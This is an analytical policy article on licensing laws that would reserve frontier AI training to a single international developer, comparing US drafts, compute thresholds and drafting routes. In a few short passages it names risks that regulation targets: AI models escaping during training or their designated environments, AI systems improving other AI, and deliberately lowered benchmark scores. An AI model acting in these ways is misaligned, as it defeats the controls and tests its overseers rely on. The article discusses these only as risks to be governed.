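# Domestic licensing laws that reserve frontier AI training to one international developer

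## What does it mean to license only one developer?

A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. American bills often call it a permit, and drug law calls it a registration. A statute sets the conditions for getting a licence and gives a national agency, the regulator, the power to grant, refuse and withdraw licences and to supervise those who hold them. In most fields many people hold licences at once, but under a single-licensee law only one body can obtain the licence.

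Some proposals would license only one developer to train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The licensee would be an international developer, meaning a body that several states create to train such systems on their joint behalf. Anyone else who trained one would break the law. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes one such body. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term without an agreed definition that usually refers to AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A treaty could create the consortium, but the companies that now train these systems answer to national law, so each participating country would also need a statute that bars its own companies from training them.

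### Training compute and thresholds

These laws restrict frontier training, which means training an AI model at or near the largest scale or highest capability yet reached. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24.

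For example, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for download in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total Meta reported.

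Drafters use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The phrase "the largest scale yet reached" would work poorly in a statute, because that scale changes with each new model and developers often keep their figures private. Developers can also estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Hausenloy and colleagues think that auditing finished systems comes too late, because a system may improve rapidly during training. They add that chips are physical objects and fairly easy to detect.

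They also concede that a fixed compute threshold misses models it was meant to catch as algorithms improve, because developers can then reach the same capability with less compute. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers compute thresholds a good initial filter for deciding which models a law covers and recommends complementing them with capability evaluations.

### Four legal forms

Under open licensing, anyone who meets the conditions can obtain a licence. An example is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill. A new federal authority would charter AI companies worth less than $1 billion, and larger ones would need Congress's approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

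Like other licensing laws, a single-licensee law forbids an activity without a license, but only one body can qualify for that license. An example is the statute that a member state of MAGIC would need.

Under an outright prohibition, no official can permit the activity, so only new legislation can allow it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would place this kind of ban on AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields.

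A temporary pause forbids the activity until some date or event. The same bill contains such a pause. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that nobody could train a system at or above 10^25 FLOP until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

For a private company, a single-licensee law and an outright prohibition have much the same effect on the day they take effect, because the company may not train under either. But a single-licensee law also gives an agency a continuing power to approve training, with application files, licence conditions and the possibility of withdrawal. Such a law is also closer to open licensing than it looks, since a legislature could turn an open scheme into a single-licensee law by rewriting the clause on who may apply.

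### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a consortium, MAGIC, with four characteristics: exclusivity, security, collective support and a focus on safety. Of these, only exclusivity calls for domestic law. MAGIC alone would be allowed to train advanced models above a set amount of compute, and a global moratorium would make all other training above that amount illegal. The moratorium would not cover narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, combines the same exclusive mandate with a global cap on compute, so that MAGIC could do its research without racing anyone.

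In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, "given current levels of compute usage in frontier models". Training Llama 3.1 405B, which has been available to download since 2024, took about 38 times as much. A country that adopted this limit now would therefore ban much more than frontier training, including any attempt to reproduce that model. Hausenloy and colleagues might well accept this, since they propose lowering the threshold over time as algorithms improve. But a legislature would have to defend the ban openly as one that reaches beyond a few giant projects.

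Another footnote describes two thresholds. Training runs at or above a "Frontier Threshold" would face mandatory national oversight, including closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits. Runs at or above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be "prohibited by default". The paper gives no separate figures for the two, but its suggestion of 10^24 is attached to the passage on runs that states must prevent, so it reads most naturally as the threshold for the ban. A ban "by default" implies that somebody can lift it, and the power to lift it for a particular applicant is a licensing power, even if the statute uses another name.

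Enforcement would begin with cloud-computing providers, which rent out data-centre capacity. Each member state would require providers on its territory to prevent training runs above the limit, and members would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues believe that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons. That conclusion seems hasty, because a developer that owns its data centre has no provider to stop it, and one that splits a run between two providers shows each only part of the total. For the longer term, Hausenloy and colleagues propose heavier measures, including a directory of advanced chips and export controls on chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment against states that stay out or fail to comply. They cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, that fewer than 100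 actors, and probably about 30, could obtain enough computing power to train a leading model.

The other three characteristics describe how the licensee would use its monopoly. MAGIC would start with systems at the level of the largest models of 2023, rebuild them so that researchers can understand and constrain them, and move to more capable ones only after showing that the earlier ones were safe. Its facility would not be connected to the internet. Staff would undergo strict background checks and sign non-disclosure agreements enforced by penalties that include imprisonment, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar projects after they left. Member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medical treatments. The paper acknowledges that central control might slow safety research and that wide participation conflicts with security.

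The paper mentions Singapore as the kind of neutral place that might host its planned single secure site, but it doesn't explore what having only one site would mean for national law. If all training took place there, only the host country would have a licensee working on its soil. In every other member state, the single-licensee law would operate as a ban, because the exception would go unused. Under the paper's looser alternative, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, the licence would be used in several countries.

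Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility or the legislation that a ban on very large training runs would require. They do sketch a sequence in which the United States and a small group of other countries, which together oversee most advanced development, first impose national moratoria on their own authority. Those moratoria would become the basis for a treaty and then for MAGIC. Because the ban would come before the licensee, a country on this path has to choose at the outset between a plain ban, which it must amend once the consortium exists, and a licensing law under which nobody can yet qualify. Hausenloy and colleagues describe their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship", which leans towards the licensing law, though they do not say how to write one.

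### United States law in December 2026

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no federal law that requires a licence to train an AI model. In *United States*, a lawyer's survey from November 2026, Tam describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and notes that the mandatory schemes before Congress are not yet law. Several states impose duties on developers but leave them free to train models. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the larger developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028.

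President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. An agency therefore could not cite section 3 as its authority for a training licence, but the clause governs only how that section is read. It does not limit Congress, and no executive order could. Press accounts can give the impression that the order goes further. The Standard, for example, described it as ruling out mandatory licensing before release.

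A commentary at Just Security, a legal and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and predicts that the courts would have blocked an attempt at once. The order's wording on licensing was still a political choice. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for the language on licensing, and that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, secured a voluntary framework while others wanted a mandatory one.

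Under that framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations, so the order has no compute threshold. The administration reportedly settled the details in early August and did not publish them. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result voluntary in name only, and Conner (2026) also uses the phrase "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*.

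Some evidence supports the critics. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, beginning with a smaller group of users. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic" federal ban in June on the use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by foreigners. But both episodes concern access to models that companies had already trained, so neither is a precedent for a training licence, which would apply earlier.

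The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has even less legal force. The signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". After a meeting on 3 December, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported target dates of 31 December 2026 for each company to have an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for a first review by the board committee.

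Democrats are about to take control of Congress, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that the outgoing Congress has not enacted lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the Sanders and Casar bill and its rivals would all have to be reintroduced. Trump can still veto legislation, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Democrats are well short of both, so any licensing statute before 2029 needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

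Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for safety duties on frontier developers, and cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. One bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensing law would instead make training unlawful until an official approves it. As the firm describes them, none of the frontier safety bills would reserve training to an international body.

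### Flexibility, enforcement and legitimacy

A country that wanted to make way for an international developer could pass a single-licensee law, or it could ban all frontier training and amend the ban later. The two options can be compared on flexibility, enforcement and legitimacy. Flexibility is how easily the state can update the law in response to new evidence, for instance by lowering a threshold as algorithms improve or by admitting the consortium once it exists. This depends heavily on who has the power to change the law. Enforcement is the state's ability to detect a forbidden training run in time to stop it, and to impose penalties that a very rich company would take seriously. Legitimacy is whether people subject to the law, and states outside the consortium, have good reason to accept the authority behind it. Critics may say that a total ban goes too far, and companies excluded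 by a single-licensee law may say the same of it, but a single-licensee law also raises the question of who chose the licensee.

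## What do the existing licensing proposals provide?

The American licensing drafts published since 2023 are designed for many applicants. Drafters of a single-licensee law could still borrow from them, because any licensing law must specify who needs permission, for which activity, above what threshold, from which office and by what criteria. Some of the drafts cover these points in detail and others barely cover them. The main frontier bill of 2026 does not require developers to obtain a licence.

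### From a licence to a test

Senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) published a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, is a five-paragraph outline, not a bill. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted press reports at the time that a bill would follow.

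In their first paragraph, the senators propose an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with it if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

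The framework has no compute threshold, and it leaves unclear whether a company needs a licence before it trains a model or only before it releases one. It also gives the oversight body no standard for judging whether a company's programmes are good enough. CSET responded that the government must define the key elements of safety, responsibility and harm before it can license AI firms properly. Because the framework covers facial recognition, many companies that have nothing to do with frontier training would need a licence. Under national security, the senators call for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models from China, Russia and other adversaries, which suggests that they were not thinking of a developer shared between rival states.

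In 2025 the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would not require a licence. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy those systems otherwise. This threshold is much easier to apply than a comparison with GPT-4. But the ban applies to deployment, so it would not stop a company from training a model.

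Some state legislators continued to propose licensing. The New York State Senate's page for *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023) describes an "advanced artificial intelligence licensing act" that would require high-risk advanced systems to be registered and licensed. A later bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025), used the same title. A state can license only what falls within its jurisdiction, so such a law would do little to secure a worldwide monopoly on training.

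### A permit for each stage of the work

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a far more detailed text, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. It is model legislation, a draft that outsiders write for legislators to adopt or adapt. The group announced it in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through its provisions one by one in *RTFB*.

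The draft would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The draft sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. A system that used less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run starts out as low-concern, and its developer needs no permission.

A system becomes medium-concern at 10^24 FLOP. Its developer must register the training plan in advance, stating who will train the model, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute they will use. The developer must then test the system every month. If the system reaches 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer must stop training and report the result, because the system now counts as high-concern and needs a permit. A system also belongs in this tier if its capabilities are at or very near the frontier of AI development.

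This is close to LawAI's recommended combination of a compute threshold and capability tests. Compute determines which developers must run the tests, and the results determine which of them must stop and apply. The weak point is that developers run the tests themselves. Deliberately lowering a benchmark score would be only a minor offence under the draft, though Mowshowitz thinks it should be a serious one.

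The MAGIC paper's ban seems to start at 10^24 FLOP. This draft requires only registration and monthly tests at that threshold, which Mowshowitz still considers too low.

High-concern systems need four kinds of permit. The hardware permit covers a particular collection of machines, and the training permit covers one system. A third permit allows its holder to possess one set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The deployment permit covers a final version of the model and a specific group of users. Developers must apply again if they substantially change the hardware, the model or the group of users, or if they want to add a feature that the training application left out. A grandfather clause covers systems that exist when the law takes effect.

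Requiring separate permits creates a lot of paperwork for a company that updates its models every few weeks. However, the separation is useful for a single-licensee law, because a state could reserve the training permit for one developer and leave the other permits open.

Developers of some specialised systems, including self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generators, would use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz objects that eligibility should depend mainly on what a system can do rather than its intended use. Jules Robins, another reader whose comments he reproduces, fears that a powerful model built for a narrow task could acquire broad abilities, because predicting supply and demand well, for instance, may require forecasting much of what happens in the world. The MAGIC proposal also exempts narrow systems, so it has the same gap.

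### How the agency would decide

The agency would write rubrics for scoring applications. For a training permit, the applicant would describe the maximum capabilities it intends the system to have and explain why they are safe. It would also need a theory that predicts how those capabilities will develop during training, and a plan for what to do if the predictions fail, which might include halting the run and telling the government. The rubric would also cover the compute budget and schedule, measures to stop the model escaping during training, detection of unauthorised access, and who would receive information as training proceeds. The agency could require outside audits, security tests that try to break into the developer's systems, limits on compute, or insurance.

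Most of these factors would suit an international developer as well as a company, but a more awkward one is the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Because the agency would score this too, a company could meet every technical requirement and still fail. Mowshowitz accepts that officials need some judgment to deal with developers who follow the letter of the rules and ignore their purpose, but he worries that the agency could favour insiders, lock out newcomers or punish a company that the administration dislikes. He would prefer more fixed requirements and fewer points. That seems right at least for the basic security measures, since a good reputation doesn't protect the weights.

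Panels of three officials, whom the draft calls "AI Judges", would decide applications. The agency would choose each panel at random and give it private technical evaluators to consult. A panel would have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions, though the draft allows for the agency lacking the capacity to meet that deadline. A refused applicant could appeal to a fixed board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

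Mowshowitz thinks this puts the burden on the wrong side. Criminal law gives defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is considered the worst error, whereas here the worse error is to approve a dangerous system. Robins identifies a partial safeguard in the legal standing of a second official in the agency to challenge a head who is not cautious enough, but he adds that confidentiality rules could hinder that official.

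The draft places "extremely high-concern" systems in a tier above high-concern ones but does not define them. The agency would have 12 months from enactment to define them and 30 months to set requirements for deployment. It would consider whether the architecture is fundamentally safe and whether mathematical proofs show that the system is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers intend. It would also consider whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate on its own, or speed up science and engineering enough to threaten national security.

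Mowshowitz thinks no system that belongs in the tier could meet these conditions with present methods, so the tier would effectively be a ban until better methods arrive. It would resemble the MAGIC paper's "Horizon Threshold", but the draft's requirements concern deployment, so a company that trained such a system for its own use might argue that it had never deployed it. To support an international monopoly, the top tier would have to restrict training explicitly. It would also have to be defined from the first day, because under the draft's timetable developers could spend a year building systems that nobody has yet classified.

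The draft would also let the president declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. Developers who defy an emergency order or train a model after being refused a permit would face felony penalties.

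Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint usually means that the state blocks something before it is published. Mowshowitz dismisses the remark as crying wolf. He is right that Duffield gives no argument, but a court would probably take the objection more seriously against a deployment permit, which controls what a company may release to the public, than against a permit to run a data centre.

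### What the 2025 draft changed

A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who create narrow AI with limited applications. Independent auditors would have to certify that a system has adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The proposal keeps the emergency powers and adds compensation for innocent parties.

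The redraft appears to require fewer permits than the four in the 2024 version. The announcement mentions permits only for deployment, together with minimum security standards for AI data centres, and the group's *Model Legislation* (2025) page describes the scheme as "permitting based on independent private audits". The redraft would burden far fewer companies than the 2024 version. It would also be a worse basis for an exclusive training law, because a developer applies for a deployment permit after the model has been trained.

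Another drawback of the spending threshold is that the exemption grows each year without anyone deciding that it should, because chips become cheaper relative to their performance and $1 billion buys more compute. A limit in FLOP would keep the amount of exempt compute fixed.

In its *Model Legislation* overview, the group conceded that the 2025 draft was ambitious for Congress that year, but described it as something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. It also invited congressional offices to split off any part they liked.

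### National licences with absolute limits

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American legislators from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote the MAGIC proposal. Developers would need a training licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which duties begin in the Center for AI Policy's draft. They would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that becomes too dangerous. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. An application licence would cover products built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that add no significant capability.

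The compute licence covers quite small data centres. A data centre running continuously at 10^17 FLOP per second would take a little over three years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer would have to combine nearly 40 data centres of that size to finish the run in a month without using a licensed one. The licence also covers a company that owns its data centre, which the MAGIC paper's checks on cloud providers would miss.

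The American brief would make the country's AI safety institute an independent agency, with fees from the industry and a commission drawn about equally from the two main parties. ControlAI's briefs for the United Kingdom and for other countries have the same three licences and thresholds as the American one. If many countries adopted them, a company refused a training licence in one country would face much the same rules in the next. But each regulator would decide for itself, and nothing in the briefs stops two regulators from licensing competing projects.

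Besides licences, the briefs contain prohibitions that apply even to models below the compute thresholds. AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, and they may not escape their designated environments. These rules would bind licensed developers and, since the briefs make no exception, an international developer too. A state that wanted MAGIC to move cautiously towards more capable systems would therefore have to rewrite the prohibitions as well as the rules on who may apply.

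The essay Keep the Future Human also combines licensing with a limit, but puts the limit first. In one of its examples, the US executive asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It encourages other countries to do the same and warns that the American pause may end if they refuse. Oversight and licensing follow within about a year, by executive order or through an existing agency. This second step looks legally weak without a new statute. The example also sets a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running AI systems, which none of the American drafts includes.

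### An international laboratory above the licences

*A Narrow Path* proposes a three-phase plan for avoiding human extinction from AI. In the first phase, countries adopt laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. These include a licensing regime run by regulators with some independence from politicians. The second phase adds international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue project. Once the controls are in place, scientists use the third phase to work out how to measure intelligence and how to build AI that is safe by design.

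The published summary of *A Narrow Path* does not name an international developer or reserve frontier training to anybody, although somebody would have to do that scientific work and an international developer would fit the plan well. A reader's comment on the plan's announcement mentions a body called GUARD but does not explain what it would be allowed to train. This does not establish that the plan's licences were designed around an international developer.

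The evidence is much clearer for the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a treaty proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It suggests sorting AI by risk. Low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated regulation, and higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards. Very high-risk AI could be developed and run only within an international joint laboratory. Nobody, including the laboratory, could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist.

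This arrangement applies open licensing, a monopoly and a prohibition to successive levels of risk. Its advantage over a law with a single threshold is that national companies could keep working under licence below the level reserved for the laboratory, and the laboratory would also face a limit. But it requires regulators in different countries to draw the line between higher and very high risk in the same place. A company planning a model near that line would have an incentive to describe it as higher-risk rather than very high-risk, and its host government might agree.

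The proposal also provides for a political council, a scientific commission, a mechanism for settling disputes, and an agency, separate from the laboratory, to set standards and monitor compliance with them.

### The turn to licensed auditors in 2026

Congress has shifted its attention from licensing developers to checking them. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, circulated in June 2026. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the bill would create transparency rules and independent verification without requiring government approval before deployment. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists a defined term for the organisations that would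 do the verifying.

Obernolte took up the same idea in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. It places the most extensive duties on "very large" frontier developers, which have revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation to assess continuously whether the developer is controlling catastrophic risk well enough.

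That organisation holds the licence. To obtain one from the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only if every element of the plan is adequate, and must revoke it if, for example, new technology makes the methods obsolete. A licensed organisation reports at least every six months. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*.

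Under this standard, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much easier to satisfy than the proofs of safety required in the Center for AI Policy's top tier, because a sufficiently useful model could pass while still posing a considerable risk.

One provision is closer to a licence for developers, though it only requires them to register and pay a fee. From a year after enactment, a large frontier developer (one with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years) may not develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and points of contact, and the section gives no grounds for refusing it. A newcomer could begin its first frontier training run before filing, because a company becomes a frontier developer only when it starts to train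 such a model, and it then has 90 days to file.

The Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending a model's development. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. The bill also makes these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a later training ban would have to amend that clause or rest on other grounds.

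The companies prefer arrangements that leave them free to train. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) notes. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed testing modeled on aviation, where a regulator certifies an aircraft design before it carries passengers. The government could block a deployment under this plan. According to the comparison in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint from the same month could not. Anthropic's version is closer to licensing, but the government would still decide at release. Aircraft certification also assumes several competing manufacturers, whereas an international monopoly would leave only one developer.

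Of the proposals in the table, only the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft and ControlAI's briefs clearly require a company to get an official's approval before training, and only the *Framework Convention* reserves a class of AI for an international developer.

| Proposal | Who needs permission, and for what | Threshold | Who decides | Main criteria | Role for an international developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
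| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Companies that develop advanced general-purpose or high-risk models; stage unclear | None in figures | Independent oversight body | Programmes for risk, testing, data and incident reporting | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developers, to deploy | Above 10^26 operations | Department of Energy runs the tests | Participation in the testing programme | None |
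| Center for AI Policy, 2024 draft | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | Registration from 10^24 FLOP; permits depend on capability | Panels of three officials in a new agency | Scored safety plans and the applicant's record | None mentioned |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 draft | Developers, to deploy | $1 billion spent on training | Frontier AI Administration | Independent audit | None mentioned |
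| ControlAI briefs | Developers, to train; data centres, to operate; firms that build applications | 10^25 FLOP for training; 10^17 FLOP per second for data centres | National regulator | Risk plans, hardware tracking and customer checks | None |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Developers of higher-risk AI | Level of risk | Licensing under common standards | Common safety standards | Sole developer of very high-risk AI |
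| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Auditors, to assess very large developers | Above 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Independence and an adequate assessment plan | None |

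## How could a licensing law be written so that only an international body qualifies?

Nobody appears to have published a statute that reserves frontier training to an international developer. The closest legal text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its definitions single out AI development that breaks the treaty's limits without explicit authorisation from an international body, the ISIA.

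LawAI concludes in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that the United States would probably need substantial new legislation to create a full scheme for licensing the hardware, creation and distribution of frontier systems. That legislation could make the training licence exclusive in five ways.

### Five drafting routes

The law could name the licensee. A clause such as "only the Multinational AGI Consortium may hold a training licence" leaves courts very little to interpret. A statute that names an organisation can also survive a court challenge. In 2024 Congress named TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, in a law that required a sale or a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld that law against a free-speech challenge in January 2025. But a law that only names the licensee sets no conditions on its structure or conduct. If the consortium's members rewrote its charter so that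 it sold its models to the highest bidder, it would keep the licence until the legislature acted. Legislators would also have to settle the name before the vote, and a later merger or reorganisation could cause a legal dispute over whether the licensee still exists.

Eligibility rules describe the licensee instead of naming it. The statute might admit only an organisation that states have created by treaty, but that alone is too loose, because CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, would qualify. A rule requiring only "a joint project of two or more governments" would be looser still. One of the four scenarios in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) is a US-led partnership between allied governments and private companies. Under the two-government rule, the United States could qualify by signing an agreement with one ally and bringing in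 its preferred developer.

A tighter law would license a body only if its treaty gives it a sole mandate to train frontier systems, the licensing country is a member, the body has no private owners, and any state can join. The last condition follows Hausenloy and colleagues, who want early and credible commitments that all nations can take part. Each condition closes a loophole but adds wording that lawyers could dispute. Two rival blocs might also each found their own body. The membership condition solves most of that problem, since few countries would join both.

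A third method is to cap the number of licences at one. A cap prevents a second licence but doesn't determine who gets the first, so a company that filed early could take it and shut out the international body. The regulator might not be free to wait for the better applicant. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the broadcasting regulator could not grant one of two mutually exclusive applications without giving both applicants a hearing. If a court applied the same reasoning to training licences, the international developer would have to compete with companies on the merits, and again at each renewal. A cap is therefore useful only alongside another rule about who may apply.

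The statute could also order the regulator to refuse any licence that conflicts with a treaty. American drug law already has a treaty clause, along with limits on the number of bulk manufacturers. With such a clause, the treaty's members could tighten the rules for everyone without waiting for each national legislature. But the clause would limit licences to one developer only if the treaty did. If a body like the ISIA authorised five developers, all five could get national licences. The clause would also give the president considerable power, because presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, as Donald Trump did with the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Once the treaty no longer bound the country, the clause would not require the regulator to refuse any licence.

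Finally, the law could stay open to everyone on paper while the regulator approves only one applicant. This option needs no new wording in a country that already licenses training, but it is the worst of the five. A company that is refused despite meeting every published criterion has a strong case in court, and a new head of the agency could end the monopoly by signing a second licence. Refusing every company by discretion would also invite suspicion of favouritism, however good the regulator's motives. The Center for American Progress makes a similar accusation against the Trump administration, which it says punishes AI companies that do not comply with its requests and pressures others to join its nominally voluntary scheme.

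A legislature might try to set requirements so high that only the international body could meet them. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, warns that excessively complex requirements could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. That seems the more likely result here too, since the richest companies could meet almost any requirement that money can satisfy.

| Route | Clarity | Who can reverse it | Lobbying and litigation |
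|---|---|---|---|
| Name the licensee | High, unless the body changes form | The legislature | One large fight before the vote; few questions of interpretation afterwards |
| Eligibility rules | Fairly high if the definitions are tight | The legislature; also the treaty's members, by changing the body | Lobbying over each condition; suits from bodies that claim to qualify |
| Cap of one | Clear about the number, silent about the holder | The legislature for the cap; the regulator for the holder, at renewal | Companies compete for the licence and sue if they lose |
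| Duty to refuse what the treaty forbids | As clear as the treaty | The treaty's members by amendment; the executive by leaving | Lobbying moves to the negotiators; suits over the treaty's meaning |
| Open licence, one grant in practice | Low | The regulator, without any change in the law | Constant lobbying of the regulator; strong claims for qualified applicants |

Eligibility rules seem the best basis for the law, with the duty to refuse as a second safeguard. With both in place, the licensee could change its name or structure without losing its status, but it would lose that status if it stopped being what the legislature had approved.

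### A worked example

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law is a convenient text for showing what has to change, because it already separates training from hardware, weights and deployment. The redraft below is an illustration. It is not anyone's bill, and the Center has not proposed it. It would rest on three sentences:

> The Administrator may issue a permit to train an extremely high-concern system, or to possess its weights, only to the International Developer. The International Developer is the organisation that holds the sole mandate to train such systems under a treaty in force for the United States, has no private owners, and is open for any state to join on the treaty's terms. The Administrator shall refuse any permit that the treaty does not allow.

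These sentences have no effect until "extremely high-concern" is defined, which the original leaves to the agency. The redraft would put a number in the Act, for illustration 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the FRONTIER Act. It would count all training wherever the machines are, including the training of any earlier model from which the new one derives. Counting across sites addresses a worry that Jules Robins raises in Mowshowitz's commentary, based on a Google paper which suggests that developers may be able to train a frontier model without gathering a stock of specialised chips. Mowshowitz expects that method to remain highly inefficient for some time.

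Capability tests would catch dangerous systems that fall below the threshold. The redraft would add a second, higher score to the original's monthly tests, and only the International Developer could continue training a system that reached it.

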